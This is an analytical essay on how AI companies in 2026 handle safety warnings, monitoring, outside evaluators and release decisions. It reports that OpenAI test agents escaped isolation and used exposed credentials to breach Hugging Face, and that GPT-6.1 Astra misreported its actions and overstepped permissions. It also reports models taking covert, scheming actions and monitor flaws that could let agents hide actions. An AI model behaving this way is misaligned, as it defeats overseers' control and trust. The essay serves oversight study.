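The employees did get an answer, although the headline says that OpenAI ignored them. The answer addressed *C*, the cost of waiting, but not *p*, the probability of harm, which the employees had written about. An executive could have given that answer after looking into the monitoring and finding the risk small, or without looking into anything. The emails would do little to show which happened unless they also recorded what the executives thought the risk was.

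### Would closer monitoring have prevented the breach?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they reached the internet through an internal service and used login credentials that other people had exposed online to get into Hugging Face. They were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the break-in to 11–13 July.

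The same report supports the employees on one important point. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write down as they work, but had used it mainly when its staff were coding with the models and much less in research and testing. OpenAI extended the system after the incident and now says the extended version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

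Nobody outside the company has confirmed that. METR (2026) spent about six days on OpenAI's premises studying the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, another non-profit, but their work did not cover checking the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI also extended the monitoring after it knew what the agents had done, and it is easier to design a monitor for behaviour that has already been seen. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless run in 10,000, it would produce 100 false alarms in a million harmless runs, and staff might soon stop taking its alarms seriously.

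OpenAI had several chances to act on warning signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents going online without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a cyber test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an internal service had failed under heavy use, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and blocked the routes they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents began getting out by another route.

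Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI replies that the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand what the message board meant. It concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Suppose monitoring catches dangerous behaviour 90% of the time, and staff who receive an alert stop the test 40% of the time. Together they prevent 36% of accidents. Raising the detection rate to 99% would increase this only to about 40%, whereas raising the rate at which staff stop the test to 90% would increase it to 81%. On 27 June, the default seems to have been to continue the test. OpenAI has since tried to improve both detection and response, and staff should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a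 serious alert is false.

The monitoring that the employees wanted might well have given OpenAI time to prevent the breach, if somebody had been willing to interrupt a test. Pressure to finish tests on time would make people less willing to do that. But no source connects the decision of 27 June to a release date. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the two emails may have been about other models.

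### How a fixed date changes the decision

A fixed launch date makes a check more expensive the later someone asks for it. Suppose a few people would need two weeks to find out whether the hospital's nurses really stop opening the chart. If the pharmacist raises her concern two months before the assistant goes live, their work is the only expense. If she raises it on the Friday before, the hospital must also cancel training sessions, keep the old system running and explain the delay to its board. If this makes the check ten times as expensive, an injury must be ten times as likely to justify it, although the danger to patients is the same.

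Some of the added difficulty of raising a concern near a deadline is unavoidable, but a company creates much of it by announcing a launch date or planning other work around it. The company can reduce this difficulty by leaving a few spare weeks before the launch, so that it can spend a week addressing a warning without missing the date.

Delays and injuries also harm different people. A delay is visible the next morning, and a particular manager is held responsible for missing her deadline. An injury may never happen, and if it does, it may come months later to people she has never met, with several teams sharing the blame. Suppose she bears a fifth of the loss from a delay, through her bonus and reputation, but only a hundredth of the loss from an injury. If delaying is right for the hospital and its patients when the chance of injury is above 5%, her own interests favour it only when injury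 is certain. Most managers are more conscientious than that, but if their company rewards punctual launches, they have to act against their own interests to delay one.

Shorter tests also produce fewer warnings. If a serious fault exists and testers have a 5% chance of finding it each day, they will find it within 60 days 95% of the time, but within a week only 30% of the time. If the chance of such a fault was 2% before testing, it falls to about 0.1% after 60 days without a finding, but only to 1.4% after a week without one.

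OpenAI faced complaints about short safety tests in 2024 and 2025. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had less than a week with o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

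More efficient tests could make up for some of the lost time. A computer can run in an afternoon what once took a team a month, if someone already knows which tests to run. Automation helps less with faults that nobody has thought of, such as those found two months into the testing of GPT-4.

Deadlines also have benefits. Testers can always think of one more test, and a product that never ships helps nobody. The tests discussed in the employees' emails were partly meant to measure what the models could do, so postponing them would have delayed those findings. That is a reasonable argument against stopping the tests, but a weak one against monitoring them more closely, unless the monitoring would have taken a long time to build.

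### Security reports from outside

Security researchers who reported flaws to OpenAI in 2026 could prove they were right and were not competing with a launch deadline. Some still had trouble getting the company to consider their reports.

In July three researchers at the security firm Hacktron used an AI model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there into some internal systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. One of them, Mohan Pedhapati, told the *Times* that OpenAI had seemed angry with them. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid $6,500 for the report.

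In September the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy non-profit, reported a flaw that exposed a ChatGPT user's private chat logs to an attacker who had already compromised the user's device. The report stalled in OpenAI's official programme for such reports. According to DT Next, it reached the right engineers only after Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, directly contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who all responded. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500, which Wardle considered low.

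Stuckey may have had a fair point about Hacktron's methods, since breaking into live systems to demonstrate a flaw can itself do damage. Programmes that pay for reports also attract many worthless ones, which probably explains some of Wardle's wait. But both cases suggest that removing the deadline would not be enough to get every warning heard. Wardle knew whom to call, but a contractor or new tester with an equally good report may not.

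### Complaints since before ChatGPT

OpenAI employees had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to a November 2026 Reuters investigation republished by The Indian Express. The report cited five people familiar with the matter. The employees argued that foreign governments and other outsiders could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

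Three of the sources described a problem closer to the Hugging Face breach. They said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools and did not always check whether a change had created a vulnerability. The sources were worried about attackers getting in rather than agents getting out, but a review might have helped prevent both.

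OpenAI says that it now reviews these tools regularly and that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world. It disputes how exposed it was, saying it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores. One source said that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. Reuters' sources were recalling conversations up to four years old. A board can also give a complaint due weight and still decide to spend the money elsewhere. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, thinks competition explains the choice. He wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

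### Why employees keep quiet

These employees spoke up, but research on organisations suggests that many others with the same doubts would not have. *Organizational Silence* (2000), by the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, explains how a whole workforce can come to withhold bad news. The silence begins with managers who dislike criticism, especially from subordinates, and who believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers keep decisions to themselves, set up few ways to report problems and react badly to dissent. Employees compare their experiences and come to believe that speaking up is dangerous and not worth the effort. The managers then hear little criticism and take the silence for agreement.

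The paper proposes a theory but does not test it. In a 2003 follow-up, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise a concern with their boss. The most common reason was fear of being viewed negatively. The sample is small, and most workers could probably recall one such occasion in a career. Morrison's 2014 and 2023 reviews cover a much larger literature, in which the same two judgements remain central: whether speaking up is safe and whether it will do any good. Much of that work relies on questionnaires, so it is better evidence of what employees say they would do than of what happened to a particular warning.

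The two judgements can be put into the same form as the rule for delaying a launch. Let *q* be the chance that speaking up changes the decision, *B* how much that would matter to the employee, *r* the chance of being punished for it, and *K* the cost of the punishment. It is in the employee's interest to speak if

*q* × *B* > *r* × *K*.

An engineer might think an email raising a safety concern has a 10% chance of changing anything and a 1% chance of getting him fired. If an executive politely answers that the schedule can't move, the engineer may lower his estimate of the first chance to 2%. That discourages him from sending another email as much as raising the risk of being fired from 1% to 5% would. A company can therefore silence its staff without threatening anyone, and its executives may not realize it.

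Judging by the formula, warnings without clear evidence are also likely to disappear first. An engineer with a transcript expects to be believed, so *q* is high. One who only senses that a model is behaving strangely expects to be dismissed, so *q* is low, even though her doubt may be the only early sign of a fault that nobody has yet defined.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

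The dismissals followed a search for a leak. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. All three researchers were worried about such designs, and Balesni had been asking AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's security staff then called in the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their chats on the messaging app Signal to disappear. A week later, according to the article, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

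OpenAI says the AI safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation. The table gives their side, drawn from their public letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and the *Journal*.

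| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | That was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details first, and senior people knew about the work |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked for her access to end, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes |

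OpenAI told NPR that the three had each broken policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their contact with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason, and that it did not object to Wang's access to the inbox itself. The company has not said publicly which information they mishandled. It may have legal reasons, or it may not want to draw attention to the secrets involved.

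The public evidence doesn't establish retaliation. The dismissals look suspicious because all three people had argued for more openness about safety and lost their jobs on the same day. But people who work closely with outside groups also have the most opportunities to break rules about outside contact, so a genuine search for a leak would probably have started with the same three. The researchers' suspicion would be more plausible if it turned out that OpenAI had kept employees who used Signal for other purposes.

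The timing also reflects a conflict between two kinds of safety concern. For years some employees had complained that OpenAI guarded its secrets too loosely. Twelve days after the dismissals, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The employees who complained had asked for stricter rules on information, but those rules also make it harder for safety researchers to show outsiders what they have found.

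### Whether colleagues now fear to speak

Korbak and colleagues write that their dismissal from OpenAI has made former colleagues afraid to speak. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Korbak told the *Journal* some are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns, and that Wang worries employees won't tell auditors what is really going on. These are secondhand accounts from people with a grievance. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader at the company wrote that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns and that it strongly agrees with the three researchers' recommendations.

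The fear could be real even if OpenAI acted properly, because *r* in the formula is the employee's own estimate. Employees who hear only that the company no longer trusted a dismissed colleague, and not what he did, such as sending a particular file to a particular person, have to guess what to avoid. The safest guess is to avoid outside researchers altogether. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help regardless of who is right about the dismissals.

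They also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four organisations that began embedded assessments there in November.

Some staff still voice concerns. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted the companies could safely release their most capable models. The report, summarised in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back a release even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal does not make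 it safe. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

The two dozen people who spoke to Axios are a small fraction of the staff at two large companies, and their accounts are partly fears about what executives will do, not records of warnings that executives overruled. But their willingness to talk to Axios doesn't refute Korbak. Talking anonymously to a journalist is less risky than sending an executive a signed email, and an employee who has given up on the email might well choose the journalist. OpenAI could check this by comparing how many concerns, and how many signed ones, its internal channels received before and after 1 October.

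## When a warning stops a release, and rules that require an answer

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. This was eight weeks before Axios reported employees' doubts about unreleased models.

According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language summary of *The Wall Street Journal*'s report, GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better than its predecessors and needed less help with long tasks. But in internal tests it deceived users more often than the previous version, misreporting which actions it had taken. It also started tasks without asking permission and tried to access external tools and services when doing so could be unsafe.

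Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness", meaning that a model should keep working when it meets an obstacle. For example, an agent reconciling a company's accounts might find one folder locked. A lazy agent would give up, while one that used a colleague's password to open the folder would finish the job by doing something nobody had authorised. CBS News reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did better on laziness than earlier models. Its worst fault was probably closely related to this improvement, which OpenAI wanted, and that makes such a fault easy to excuse.

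News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or postponed it. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls it a delay. InfoCity reports that OpenAI decided against releasing this version but expects to train its base model further, use it for new models in the GPT-6 series, and study what caused the faults. OpenAI therefore lost less by stopping the release than it would have by scrapping the model entirely. Customers could also keep using GPT-6 Astra, released only weeks before.

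### Why this warning succeeded

The testers could compare the new model with the old one. Suppose the old model misreported its work in 20 of 1,000 test tasks and the new one in 40. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 tries, so a product manager couldn't dismiss it as a matter of a tester's taste. The staff who thought the GPT-4o update felt "slightly off" had no such figures. However, OpenAI hasn't published the actual rates for GPT-6.1 Astra. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but noted that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

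OpenAI also had a standard to judge the model against. Jain called it an "extremely high bar", but Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that the company had not publicly stated what staying within scope and authorisation means. A limit written down before the tests may have decided the outcome, but if executives judged the results only afterwards, they might have passed the same model in a calmer month.

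The week before the September announcement, OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had visited government websites without authorisation. NPR notes that Altman was due to address OpenAI's developer conference the day after the announcement, and that AI executives were to meet President Trump the same day. Releasing a model known to exceed its permissions would have been embarrassing then. But InfoCity reports that the pause in training did not apply to GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI judged this model on its own results.

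It probably helped that a senior executive was responsible for safety and could defend the decision in public, but none of these reports says who made the decision or whether anyone argued for release. The evidence fits an explanation with three parts: the finding was strong and measured, the company was receptive, and ignoring the finding would have hurt the company. It can't show whether the finding alone would have been enough to stop the release.

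### Claude Opus 4 and an outside adviser

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, gave a similar warning in 2025 after Anthropic asked it to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally, because it found that the model schemed and deceived so often when deceit would help it. Anthropic published the advice in the system card for the finished model in May 2025.

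Anthropic said the early version was far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and that later training had largely corrected this. Its confidence in the released model came from its own tests of later versions, not from a second assessment by Apollo. The launch did not go against Apollo's advice, because the warning concerned the early version and Anthropic released a later one. But Anthropic's staff had noticed similar problems themselves, so the company might have retrained the model even without Apollo's warning.

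Apollo tested Claude Opus 4 again in a joint study with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini all took covert actions, meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to their task. The study used controlled situations designed to elicit such behaviour. It doesn't establish whether Anthropic had fixed the fault in the early version, but it suggests that deception was not confined to that version or to Anthropic's models.

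In the same study, OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI cautions that the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised that they were being tested. Barez has the same worry about GPT-6.1 Astra. He wants evidence from beyond the tests that revealed a problem, because training a model to do better on those tests doesn't necessarily remove the problem.

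Apollo gave its advice while Anthropic was still training the model, so Anthropic could respond to a serious finding with more training instead of missing a launch. The drawback of testing early is that the developer can truthfully reply to almost any criticism that the model has since changed. Having the same outside group repeat its tests on the final version would show whether its criticisms still apply, but would take a week or two near the launch.

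### Releasing part of a system

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. It released the model anyway, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

Such a restriction, like starting the hospital assistant on one ward, can be worthwhile even when harm is too unlikely to justify a full delay. But the company has to be able to separate the dangerous use from the others. Few customers need a model to find ways into other people's computers, and a company can check the identity of those who do. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were harder to isolate, because a model that misreports its own work may do so in any task. A company could take away such a model's access to email and files, but users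 would then lose most of what they wanted an agent for. Emotional dependence is even harder to isolate, because a feature that harms one user may be one that another enjoys safely.

A restriction can also fail, because attackers will look for wording that gets round a refusal and a tester with full access may lose control of an account. The developer therefore needs to treat later reports of a leak as new evidence about the launch, and to decide in advance who can switch the feature off.

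### Who may say no

The people who can block an OpenAI launch have changed over the years, and they once included Microsoft. In 2023 OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve any model above a certain level of capability before either company could deploy it. GPT-4 was the first model the board reviewed. Microsoft had a financial interest in launching OpenAI's models, so it wasn't neutral, but OpenAI's managers couldn't waive its approval alone.

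Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision. The board can reverse that decision, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The board could therefore agree with a tester whose warning the leadership rejected, but only if it hears about the warning.

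When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* left the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and, Semafor reported, dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 requires a suitable internal governance body to approve the safety argument for a dangerous model before general release, but does not name an individual responsible for the decision.

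In all three companies, someone responsible for the business takes part in the decision or appoints those who do. This is normal in industry, and an executive who weighs the whole case may decide better than a safety officer who sees only the risks. But it means a safety team's recommendation is advice unless the framework makes it binding.

Frameworks do that for a short list of dangers. In early 2024, OpenAI's framework covered cybersecurity, chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, persuasion, and a model's ability to act autonomously, according to OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024). The 2025 version no longer treats persuasion as a tracked category, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework that year.

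A biology study of GPT-4 illustrates how a threshold helps experts. OpenAI designed the tasks with outside biosecurity specialists, then randomly divided biology experts and students into two groups. One group could use the internet and what they already knew, and the other could also use the model. GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement. A biologist who warns about a newer model can ask OpenAI to repeat the comparison, and the framework sets out the required response if the improvement is large.

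Experts on emotional dependence have no equivalent. OpenAI now tests for emotional reliance before launches, but a poor score doesn't automatically block a release, as its 2026 releases showed. It shelved the adult mode as an ordinary business decision, outside its framework for severe risks. A limit on dependence is hard to set, partly because studies take months and people disagree about how much attachment is harmful. Still, OpenAI could set a limit for something narrower, such as how often a model discourages a simulated user from seeing friends.

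### Rules written before the results

A threshold is more useful if a company sets it before anyone knows the score. Suppose the maker of an AI agent will test it on 500 tasks and won't release it if it misreports its work on more than five. An agent with a true misreporting rate of 0.5% has about a 4% chance of failing this test, while one with a rate of 2% has about a 93% chance. The company can use these figures to debate whether the rule is too strict before it runs the test. If the debate happens afterward, with a launch date two weeks away, people who want to launch will find reasons not to count the sixth failure.

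The rule must also cover retests. If engineers make a small change that doesn't help and run 500 new tasks, the agent with the 2% failure rate has a 7% chance of passing. With three attempts, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 18%. The company should count every attempt, or require a larger test after a failure.

Even when a company fixes a threshold in advance, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI would take over so much of the company's own research that progress became hard to control. The evaluation group METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that those models had already crossed the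 early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. If a company disregards the threshold because the present risk is low, however, the threshold no longer gives any warning.

### Arguments that a warning can break

A safety case sets out a claim that a system is safe, the steps that support the claim, and the evidence for each step. For the hospital assistant, the claim might be that its summaries will never cause a patient to receive a drug they are allergic to. One step would be that the summary nearly always includes allergies, and another would be that a nurse opens the full chart before giving a new drug.

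The pharmacist's warning contradicts the second step. Without a safety case, a manager can agree that the observation is interesting and carry on, but a safety case requires the manager to show that nurses do open the chart, replace that safeguard with another, or admit that the argument no longer supports the launch.

Apollo's work inside OpenAI, which began with an agreement in November 2026, has a similar structure. As quoted by thezvi, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developers' control:

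- training did not reward it
- strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them
- people could detect the reasoning behind it

The employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about weak monitoring were in effect disputing the last of these claims. If OpenAI had relied on that claim in writing, replying that "the models must come out on time" would not have answered their objection.

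The weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want the system to be safe. They choose the steps of the argument, so a reviewer can check every step and still miss a danger the argument leaves out. When METR reviews a developer's report, it starts from the developer's argument. This is quicker than building an independent account of the risks, but it lets the developer decide where the reviewers look first.

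Written replies improve such reviews. When METR assessed an Anthropic report from February 2026, it had a draft of the company's internal review, five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the text, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR also used an unredacted text for an earlier review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) published separate documents on the February and March versions of that report and listed the differences between its two reviews, so readers can see whether METR's view changed when Anthropic revised its argument.

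### Outsiders inside the building

Reviewers who depend on what a company sends them may not know what to ask for. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work with that access.

Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports from Reuters. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as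 it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR is the only evaluator with that level of access. SecureBio, a non-profit, has the narrow task of reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans an intermediate level for evaluators who receive more information and can publish without approval. For now, outside biology specialists have less freedom than METR to publish a warning, even though biology is where a domain expert's warning might matter most.

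OpenAI's comparable exercise was smaller. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, separately from their inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes two of the flaws. One could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors. The other might have let OpenAI's coding agents escape their restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

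In November OpenAI agreed to further pilots with four organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually complete terms for its pilot and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares this pilot with the two METR arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
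| When | From October 2026 | Three weeks, July to August 2026 | Six weeks from December 2026 |
| Who | Six people | One from each organisation | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Access | Roughly that of internal risk teams | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety-case documents |
| What the public gets | METR's own assessments | A broad summary of a 61-page private report | Transluce's report, without results on internal-only models |
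| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Sensitive information, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose redactions | Non-public information, and Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |

The right to disclose a redaction matters because if evaluators can say that a company removed something important, readers can take some reassurance when the evaluators don't say so. Under the terms of OpenAI's summer exercise, readers of the public summary could not learn from the researchers alone whether OpenAI had removed a minor technical detail or a central finding. METR later said that OpenAI had redacted some of its findings, according to Hindustan Times. METR and Redwood expect more openness in future evaluations.

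Anthropic has also had broader rights than its October agreement suggests. For METR's November review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the review's conclusions depended on it. METR says the review describes every redaction important to its conclusions.

### What embedded evaluators can and can't do

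An evaluator working inside a company gives worried employees someone else to tell. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. At OpenAI, employees the company hasn't approved in advance can contact Apollo's team, but NPR reports that the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people. But an engineer who wants to report a concern about his manager is unlikely to use a channel that alerts the company first, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

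Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above OpenAI's management, and it can take disputes about access to the same committee. It will also make public which access requests OpenAI refused. The directors will receive any serious finding in writing from someone who doesn't report to the chief executive, though they don't have to act on it.

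None of OpenAI's four pilots examines whether the company follows its own safety practices, which thezvi regards as the main job of such an evaluator. Apollo, METR and Transluce will study models, tests and monitoring, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. To learn how OpenAI treats warnings, an evaluator would take twenty of them and follow each to a decision. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out an assessment in early 2027 that may come closer to this, using information about how test results affect decisions to release a model.

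Critics also question how independent the evaluators are. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which gives it a reason to be harsh, but the published terms support much of the complaint. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, and Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but neither precaution removes an evaluator's wish to be invited back.

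UA.News reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. The AI arrangement is weaker, because a bank can't choose its examiners or end their visit, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. The accord that both companies signed at the White House in September commits them to outside evaluation, but it is voluntary.

Having access to a company's records doesn't guarantee that evaluators will understand them, either. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who studied the Hugging Face breach had so much material that they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If a company has too many records for six people to read, the evaluators, not the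 company, should choose which ones to sample.

### Duties in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents from retaliation for reporting activities by the company that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report internally and send whoever makes a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken.

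The monthly update is close to a duty to reply. An employee who had used that channel to warn about monitoring would have heard every month what the company had found. But the law defines catastrophe on much the same scale as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. It also protects employees rather than outside advisers, so the psychologists on OpenAI's council would have to rely on other laws or on the company's goodwill.

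Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to decide in advance which risks they will accept and, in many cases, to let outside evaluators examine their most capable models. The code calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice, and that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. They propose a common way of classifying access. Without one, a company could describe a three-week escorted visit and an open-ended stay by six people in the same words.

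American transport law has a stronger rule about replies. When the NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, sends a safety recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary has 90 days to answer in writing. The answer must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and must give reasons for a refusal. The NTSB can't force the department to act, but it publishes its recommendations and tracks what becomes of each one. Anyone can therefore read why the department refused a recommendation and count how many it refused, but no such count is possible for warnings inside AI companies.

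This rule would need changes to work before a launch. Ninety days is longer than some models spend in safety testing, so the reply would have to be due before release rather than a fixed number of days after the warning. The NTSB also spends a year or more on an investigation and issues a limited number of recommendations, whereas testers may file dozens of findings a week. A company could reserve formal replies for warnings where a tester or a council of advisers requests one. The rule also binds a government department rather than a company such as Uber. A private firm would object to publishing its reasons while the product was still secret, but it could publish them at launch.

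### What these rules cost

If testers and advisers sent a company 400 formal warnings a year and each reply took six hours, the replies would take 2,400 hours, which is more than one full-time employee's work. A large AI developer would hardly notice this, but a hospital's five-person software team would. If a rule also delays releases, the delay will usually cost more than writing the replies.

Rules can also make the warnings worse. If a tester expects blame for every danger she failed to report, she will report anything that might conceivably go wrong. The pharmacist might protect herself by warning about 95% of harmful systems and 60% of harmless ones, instead of 80% and 20%. She would miss fewer dangers, but each warning would raise the probability of an injury only from 2% to about 3%. The manager would then be right to launch despite all of them. If every warning had to include a probability,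 she could protect herself by writing "1%" without misleading the manager.

Outside evaluators also create a security risk. AI companies fear that evaluators will pass secrets to competitors, and an evaluator's own systems may be easier to attack than a developer's. METR's *Updates* lists two incidents from 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Some redactions therefore protect the public as well as the company, which is a reason to let evaluators describe what kind of material was removed.

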